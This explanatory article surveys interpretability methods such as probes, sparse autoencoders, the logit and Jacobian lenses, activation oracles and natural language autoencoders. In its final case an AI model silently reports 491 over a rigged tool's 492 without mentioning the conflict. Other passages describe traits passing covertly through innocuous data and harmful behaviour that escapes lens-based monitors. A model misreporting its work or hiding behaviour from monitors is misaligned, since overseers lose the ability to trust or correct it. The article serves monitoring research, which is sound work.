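The general argument works for any network, provided the changes are small. Let **d** be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let **g** list how much the output on some unrelated prompt rises when each weight rises by one unit. The teacher's output on that prompt then shifts by **g** · **d**, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training a student from the same starting weights to match this output moves its weights along **g** by an amount proportional to the shift. The part of that movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to (**g** · **d**)². Because a square is never negative, the student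 moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance, whatever the prompt is about. In the toy example, **d** is (1, 0) and **g** is (1, 1), so (**g** · **d**)² is 1.

If the student has a different origin, its **g** is different and the square becomes a product of two unrelated numbers, which can be negative. For the second student, **g** is (−1, 1) and the product is 1 × (−1) = −1. Cloud and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the trait passed between models of the same origin. But the argument only approximates their experiment. Their teacher had an instruction in its prompt, which changes its activations but not its weights, and their students took many training steps instead of one small one.

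Researchers don't yet know how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient retraining method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, so there is some doubt about whether LoRA also explains the GPT results, which were among the most reliable.

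A person could read the teacher model's numbers for a long time without detecting its obsession with cats. Suppose the obsession raises the chance of one particular number from 3.0% to 3.1%. No single sequence would look odd. Someone who already knew the normal rate would have to count about 116,000 numbers before the difference reached two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. Even then, they would know only that the number was slightly too common, which wouldn't suggest a connection to cats.

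The numbers contain the information, but the decoder for it is another copy of the model. To recover it, an inspector could train a model of the same origin on the numbers and then ask that model about its favourite animal. With only the numbers, or with a model from another company, the inspector would probably find nothing.

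## Reading single concepts from activations

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, and its reports about itself are hard to check. An observer with access to the model's activations can look there for concepts the reasoning left out. But an activation is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the observer has to work out which combinations of them stand for concepts such as "spider" or "ant".

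### Training a probe

A probe, or small classifier, usually multiplies each number in the activation **h** by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

The function σ gives 0.5 for a total of zero, close to 1 for large positive totals, and close to 0 for large negative totals. A researcher collects activations from texts labeled as having or lacking the property, and a training procedure adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels.

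Suppose we want to know whether a text is about an animal, and we have four labelled activations of two numbers each. Training might settle on **w** = (2, 0) and *b* = −2:

| Activation | About an animal? | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | yes | 4 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| (−1, 2) | no | −4 | 0.02 |

A new text with the activation (1.5, 2) gets a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the probe classifies it as about an animal. If the probe correctly classifies many new texts, the information is decodable.

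Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler method, which averages the activations from many texts about a concept and uses the average as the concept's direction. Researchers often subtract the average for other texts first. In the example, that gives (2.5, 0.5) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (3, −1). The −1 appears only because the two animal texts happened to have lower second numbers. Such coincidences also occur in real data. If every animal text in the training set also mentioned a farm, a probe could score perfectly by detecting farms.

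### Decodable but unused

As the earlier letter-counting example showed, a powerful probe can also compute a property that the model never did. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have worked out labels made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising which word goes with which label. Suppose one probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy and gets 92% on the random labels, while a simpler probe gets 95% and 60%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower accuracy on nouns and verbs.

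A probe can pass this test and still detect information the model doesn't use. For example, two models could both have the activation (2, 1) at some layer. One triples the second number and doesn't use the first, while the other adds the two numbers, so both answer 3. The animal probe works equally well on both because its only input is the activation.

Changing the first number from 2 to 0 lowers the probe's probability from 0.88 to 0.12 in both models. The first model still answers 3, but the second now answers 1, so only the second was using the number that the probe reads. This change is an *intervention*, and without one a probe can't tell the two models apart. More than one causal explanation can sometimes fit the result of an intervention, but it tests whether a model uses the information a probe reads, which a probe score can't do.

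### Sparse autoencoders and legible neurons

A probe finds only the concepts somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that looks for concepts without labels. It turns an activation **h** into a long list of strengths *f*, most of them zero, then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one learned pattern per strength. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

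(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The number λ sets how heavily to penalise large strengths. For example, the toy activation (2, 1) could be split into two parts cat and one part dog, or into three parts cat, two parts dog and one part fish. The strengths add up to 3 in the first split and 6 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty. A person or another model then names each pattern by looking at the texts where it is strong.

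*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable patterns from a one-layer language model. Researchers had high hopes that it would scale. Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simple models were failing on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different maps. Attempts to use the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. The usual summary scores often can't distinguish something the model learned from a pattern that an autoencoder would find even in a network with random weights.

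Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single *neurons*, the individual numbers that a feed-forward block computes between its two tables of weights, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped publish that example in 2020 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the example and that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, published by the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that a revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

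Cammarata's early audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counts the positive and negative directions of each neuron separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons were interpretable, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, so it doesn't explain the difference, but better tools or a looser standard could. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns against comparing the 1.7% and the 90% directly.

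Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still mix concepts. One neuron in the essay supposedly tracks the feeling of vindication when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive one. If descriptions can be that specific and flexible, an imaginative reader could find a common theme in almost any set of texts.

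Another of Cammarata's examples is more convincing because the description of the neuron predicted something he hadn't yet seen. The neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

Even accurate labels for every neuron might not explain a model's behaviour, which depends on how neurons act together. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but contribute to something dangerous when another neuron is active.

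### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The *logit lens* applies a model's unembedding matrix *W* early. It takes the activation at some middle layer, rescales it, multiplies it by *W* and reads off the likeliest tokens:

logit lens(**h**) = softmax(*W* norm(**h**))

This shows roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers it often gives nonsense, because those layers may represent information differently from the last layer.

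The logit lens can go wrong in the toy model if an early layer stores everything a quarter turn away from the final arrangement and later layers turn it back. An activation that will end up as (2, 1) is then still (−1, 2) at the early layer. Applying the unembedding matrix there gives logits of −1 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for fish, so the logit lens ranks dog first, although the model's final output will rank cat first.

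*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper from Anthropic that introduced the spider example, corrects for this with the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each number in one activation changes when somebody nudges each number in another. Gurnee and colleagues nudge the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and measure the effect on the final layer at that position and every later position *t′*. They average the resulting tables over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

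*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t′*) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

The lens then multiplies the activation by this table before the unembedding:

Jacobian lens(**h**) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ℓ **h**))

In the toy example, *J* is the quarter turn back, written as a table with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the activation (−1, 2) by *J* gives 0 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 2 and −1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = 1. The activation becomes (2, 1), so the lens ranks cat first. The logit lens is the special case where *J* leaves the activation unchanged.

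A Jacobian computed from a single prompt would mix what a pattern generally represents with how the model is using it in that prompt. A pattern for "spider" might make "eight" more likely when the question is about legs, and "silk" more likely when it is about webs. These effects vary across texts, but the pattern should still tend to make the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging the Jacobians over many texts keeps this shared effect.

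Suppose the toy model's later layers give a table with the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0) on one prompt, and (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) on another. The first table turns (−1, 2) into (1, 1), so cat and dog tie. The average of the two tables is the quarter turn, which gives the right answer.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a table for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps in between. Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper publicly, suggests that this is because a method trained on correlations learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet. He says the tiny nudge used in the Jacobian lens is too small to set off that further processing, so its effect depends more on what is in the activation now. He also notes that most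 of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. In the paper's tests, versions that consider only the next token do slightly better than the logit lens.

### What the word lists look like

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a person reads the top few at a chosen layer and position. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the list switched to the rest of the word. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top first, then 42, then 49, matching the order of the steps in the calculation.

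The Jacobian lens also works on models from outside Anthropic. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. This test covers only one prompt on one small model. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 texts to compute the average. The paper's tests suggest that ten texts work almost as well as a thousand, so anyone with a downloadable model can build a lens with fairly little computation.

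A word in the readout is not necessarily a separate thought. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude read lists of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words it hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of those read so far at any one time. A readout full of animals is therefore probably best interpreted as "animals", and concluding that the model was representing a whale would be reading too much into it.

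### Checking where the words come from

The readout may also reflect the model's processing less than it seems to. Someone who expects "lion" will notice it, and some words rank highly whatever the model is doing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* with Qwen3-Omni, a model that answers questions about recordings. They used the logit lens, which takes less compute, at the positions where the model takes in the sound.

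Each question had four printed answers, and the team checked which one ranked highest in the readout. They then kept the text the same and replaced the recording with either a different clip from the same category or silence. The scores below weight each answer position equally, so guessing scores 25%.

| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
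| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

In the early layers, silence scores almost as well as the real clip's 41%, so most of that score is not evidence that the model recognised the sounds. In the middle layers, the real clip beats silence by 18 points, but silence fills fewer positions. The method takes each answer's best rank at any position, so longer clips have more chances to score well. The different clips are about the same length as the real ones, so the 8-point gap between them is a fairer measure. That gap is modest but probably real, since chance would produce one this large less than 2% of the time.

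In the paper's most striking example, the model was given a recording about a president who resigned, and the readout contained "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". When the researchers asked the model to transcribe the clip, it wrote garbage, so they suggest that it inferred these concepts instead of hearing the words. They admit that a failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody said "Watergate". If somebody did, the example demonstrates speech recognition and provides little evidence of reasoning.

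To test whether the model used the sound, Fan and colleagues took ten clips that it answered correctly only with the sound. They copied activations from the run with sound into the run without. This restored the right answer for all ten clips when they copied into the early layers, for nine in the middle layers, and for none in the last fifth of the network, so by then the model had already used the sound. The test can't isolate the role of the middle layers, because anything copied into the early layers also affects them.

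### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each word has its own pattern, or direction, in the activation, and the lens measures how much of each pattern is present. In a more specific test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts for two words and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the first number in an activation is the amount of "spider" and the second is the amount of "ant", the swap turns (2, 0.5, 5) into (0.5, 2, 5). Real word patterns overlap, so the calculation has to separate them first.

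This swap changed Claude's answer to the spider question from 8 to 6, so the model had used its representation of a spider to reach the answer. A direct link from webs and legs to the number eight was therefore not its only route on this prompt.

To check that one example wasn't luck, the team tried 50 prompts that each needed one unstated step, replacing the original concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance, though many swaps failed on all three models.

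Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer "8" for "6". This is evidence against a less interesting explanation for the animal swap's success, which is that the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8", so replacing it with "ant" adds part of a "6". If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive. On some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the separation may not be as clean in every model.

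The rhyme experiment is harder to dismiss. Claude had to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". Before it started the second line, the lens showed "fight" in its activations, and the line ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a word it hadn't yet written.

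In another test, Claude had to choose A or B after reading whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. The lens showed "repeat" after a good result and "switch" after a bad one. Swapping those patterns reversed the choice in both cases, although neither word was a possible answer.

A model can also use a single representation to answer several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when researchers replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China", its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to those for China. But across the full set of 16 kinds of question, which also covered months, animals and number words, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.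 In most failures, the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may have been using a representation that the lens doesn't capture.

### What survives without these patterns

The team also deleted the ten strongest word patterns at each position across a band of layers. They kept the patterns for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletions would disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to write the answer.

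| Little changed, even with heavy removal | Fell below an undamaged Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Multi-step reasoning (near zero) |
| Finding the odd one out | Recalling trivia answers |
| Finding answers in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging grammar | Completing analogies, decoding ciphers and writing sonnets |

Claude still wrote fluently. Most of its next-token predictions changed far less on ordinary text than on the reasoning prompts. Where they did change, the model often predicted a generic continuation that didn't reflect the passage's subject or setting.

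On mathematics problems, removing the patterns hurt Claude's performance much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. This fits the argument from architecture in the discussion of written reasoning, since Claude doesn't need to keep steps in its activations once it has written them down.

Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks automatic and the damaged ones flexible, by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought and things that require it. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both depend on remembered facts, yet only trivia suffered. They acknowledge that intuition doesn't always predict which tasks need the patterns, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever survives when the patterns are removed. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive, but the experiment still shows that the damage is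 selective.

### The part without words

These word patterns explain a small share of the variation in the activations. The team rebuilt each activation as closely as possible from about 25 word patterns, roughly the number that are active at once. After allowing for what random patterns would explain, the word patterns never explained more than 10% of the variation in the layers the team measured.

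A number's share of the variance in an activation measures how much it varies, not how much the later layers rely on it. Suppose one number varies between −3 and 3 and another between −1 and 1. The second accounts for a tenth of their combined variance, since 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1, but the later layers could rely on it entirely.

For 90 prompts with an unstated step, the researchers built an ordinary probe for the missing concept by averaging activations. They split the probe's direction into a part made of word patterns, which held about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the word-pattern part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's word patterns at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from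 later layers turning it back into word patterns.

So this kind of reasoning depends mostly on the readable tenth. The other nine tenths still matter for other tasks, such as continuing the Spanish passage and breaking lines at the right width.

The length of a line can become readable, though, when the model is asked about it. When Claude was asked how many characters were in the line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65. When Claude was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". An observer could therefore make hidden information readable by asking about it, but the readout would then reflect a model answering that question and wouldn't show what was readable beforehand.

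A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using a concept. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour reinforced often enough in training might run without these patterns, as continuing a Spanish passage does. A monitor that relied on the lens would then miss it.

### Where the lens falls short

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. This could mean that these layers have not yet formed concepts the model could put into words, or that an average Jacobian doesn't work across so many layers. To look for the boundary without using the lens, the team gave Claude an artificial blend of two country names and gradually changed the mixture. In early layers the activation also changed gradually, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped from one country to the other. Something in the model changes around the depth where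 the lens starts to work, but this doesn't prove that the earlier layers hold nothing readable.

The lens also has only one pattern for each token, and many concepts take more than one token to express. "Prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to put together. A concept without a convenient token may not show up at all. Chinese can fit longer phrases into single tokens. In Qwen, Nanda's group found a Chinese token meaning "what does it mean", which tended to appear after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or a song. Suppressing it and similar tokens made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that relying on an English vocabulary may hide concepts the model has.

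Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Nanda also expects false positives, and recommends the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

He also distinguishes reading a program's variables from reading its algorithm. The readouts of 21, 42 and 49 show values the model reached, in order. They don't show how it got from 21 to 42, because doubling, adding 21 to itself and recalling a memorised fact would all produce the same readouts.

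A list of words for the concepts found in an activation doesn't show how those concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a claim that spiders have eight legs, a question about whether they do, or a memory of somebody denying it. Expressing the difference takes a sentence. Natural language autoencoders are meant to produce such sentences, but they require more computation and carry a greater risk of confabulation.

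## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can show how the concepts in an activation relate to each other, which a list of words can't. Unlike a probe, a sentence also isn't limited to concepts that somebody chose in advance. Language models already write sentences well, so researchers have tried to get them to describe activations.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest method needs no training. A language model can repeat or summarise a message in its prompt, and in early 2024 two groups replaced the message with an activation. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) wrote a prompt with a placeholder and a request to repeat the previous message. They ran the model on the text they wanted to study and copied one activation. Then they ran it on the new prompt, with the copied activation in the placeholder's position. The new prompt didn't contain the original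 text, so anything the model wrote about that text had to come from the activation or from its general knowledge.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to trace how a model processes a name. They took activations from the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. Activations from early layers produced text about Great Britain, later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and still later ones produced text about Alexander.

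This method's translations can include general knowledge that didn't come from the activation. A model that has written "Mount Everest" may well add "is a popular tourist attraction", even if the activation had nothing to do with tourism. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much the activation raises its probability. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.89. After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.80 either way, so its score would be zero and a reader can ignore it.

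A model often handles activations from its middle layers badly when they are given to it as input, because its ordinary training never includes such input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the target model to answer questions about these activations. To produce training questions with known answers, they put an instruction, such as an order to talk like a pirate, in front of a conversation and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then gave the copy activations from the conversation and trained it to produce the right answers.

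### Activation oracles

Earlier models of this kind were trained for narrow tasks, such as describing a model's internal representation of its user. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called an oracle, to answer any question about an activation. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive.

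The activation **v** enters near the start of the oracle's network, where the placeholder already has an activation **h** of its own. Karvonen and colleagues rescale **v** to the length of **h** and add the two:

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| **v** / |**v**|

For example, if **h** is (3, 4), its length is 5. If **v** is (0, 10), rescaling makes it (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and rescaling puts them all on the same scale. When the team replaced **h** at this layer instead of adding to it, activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

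They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a hidden instruction | 64,000 | A model that can read the instruction |
| Answer yes or no about a text, such as whether a statement is true | 336,000 | Existing labelled datasets |
| Predict the words before or after the activation | 600,000 | The text itself |

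The third task needs no labels, so it can use any text. It also trains the oracle extensively to predict nearby words, which isn't quite the same as reading out what the model has computed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether variety helped by adding one training task at a time and evaluating the oracles on problems unlike any in training. The oracle trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Because adding a task also adds examples, they also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. One mixture used only the first two tasks, while 60% of the examples in the other involved predicting nearby words. The second did better on most tests despite containing far fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million examples worked better still, so variety and quantity both seem to matter.

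The improvements did not always make the oracles accurate. In one test, the team trained models on facts about invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Untrained copies of the open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 5% of the time, and fully trained oracles did so about 14% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference for that model.

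Better training questions also help. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that activations often don't contain the answers to the LatentQA questions, which may teach an oracle to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark, where chance is 0, from 0.244 to 0.310. With several other changes, it reached 0.435. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but found the new oracle noticeably less vague.

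### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can know that a hidden instruction told a model to talk like a pirate, but nobody knows everything that an ordinary activation represents, so nobody can write correct descriptions for a model to learn from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such descriptions by using two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

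Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five short pieces of text describing an activation, and the activation itself, multiplied by a fixed number, replaces the embedding of a placeholder in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final set of learned weights converts its last activation into the reconstruction **ĥ**. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

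loss = average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²

A loss of 0.6 could be good or bad, depending on how much the activations differ from one another in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compare it with the loss from always guessing the mean activation **h̄**. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²) / (average of |**h** − **h̄**|²)

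In the toy model where the first number favours "cat" and the second favours "dog", take the activations (2, 1) and (0, 3). Their mean is (1, 2), and each has a squared distance of 2 from it. Suppose the verbalizer describes the first as "mostly cats, some dogs" and the second as "dogs", and the reconstructor turns these into (1.8, 1.4) and (0.6, 2.2). The squared errors are:

- first activation: 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2
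- second activation: 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.0

The average error is 0.6, so the FVE is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. (A real NLA first scales every activation to a length of one.)

If the verbalizer had written "pets" both times, the description would have been true of both activations but wouldn't have distinguished them. The reconstructor could have done no better than guess (1, 2) for both, and the FVE would have been 0.

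An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of a description is true. It also doesn't mean the description covers 70% of what the model uses, because a number's share of the variance doesn't show how much the later layers rely on it.

### Training the two models

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

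One of these texts stops partway through the word "Joseon" in the title of a Korean chronicle. In its summary, Claude notes that the name needs completing, the style is formal history, and the story is about to move to a cabinet meeting. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so the summary is an informed guess about what the target model might represent. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

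After that, the two models train together without any summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because it produces separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly as numbers can, so the team uses reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely, and has little effect on the other two.

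The FVE rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. It ended between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't reward text that a person can understand. In the toy example, the verbalizer could write "xq" for (2, 1) and "zv" for (0, 3). Once the reconstructor had learned this code, the FVE would be 1. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs similarly degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE went up. The verbalizer could also copy out the original text. The reconstructor is made from the target model's own layers, so processing the same text would put it in nearly the same state as the target model.

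Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the readable English to two things outside the reconstruction loss. The warm start gets the verbalizer writing English summaries, and a penalty then discourages it from changing its style too much. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had just after the warm start. A length limit also helps prevent copying, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. Some descriptions still quote sentences from the original text.

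Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor didn't depend on exact wording or order. But a code based on topics could survive all these changes. If the verbalizer mentioned weddings whenever an activation had some unrelated property, the French version would mention weddings too. The team found little evidence of hidden codes, but thinks enough further training would probably produce them. The descriptions' writing quality had already declined steadily during training.

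### A rhyme, a language and a wrong number

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present several cases in which they checked a description by another method. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about somebody who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model's line ended with "a starving rabbit".

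To test whether this state affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction **Δ** that leads from rabbit to mouse, and they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

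**h** → **h** + α |**h**| **Δ** / |**Δ**|

α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the activation correctly, because the direction came from the reconstructor, which might have produced much the same direction from handwritten rabbit and mouse descriptions. Adding any direction related to mice might also make the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan.

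Another experiment helps answer that last objection. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, which is hard to explain as a boost to a word in the edited text. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. The model may have responded to the added direction much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

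The second case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause this, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

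This made the researchers suspect the training data. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model could have learned to detect signs of a foreign speaker in English text, because those signs would predict the language of the answer. The researchers looked for such examples in the training data and found them.

This is probably the most convincing of the cases, because the descriptions led to the discovery of faulty training data, which can be verified without trusting the NLA. But the data can't confirm the exact wording of the descriptions, since a model trained on those examples could have represented either "this user is really Russian" or "the answer will be in Russian".

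In the third case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model had worked out the answer beforehand or had seen 492, doubted it and redone the calculation. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 in advance and gone back to that result.

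The team checked this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal pattern contributes to an output. A pattern for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question. The model's answer depended on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more on the early result. The graph therefore supported the description and added a detail. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model misreported the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation fits the timing, but the graph doesn't test it.

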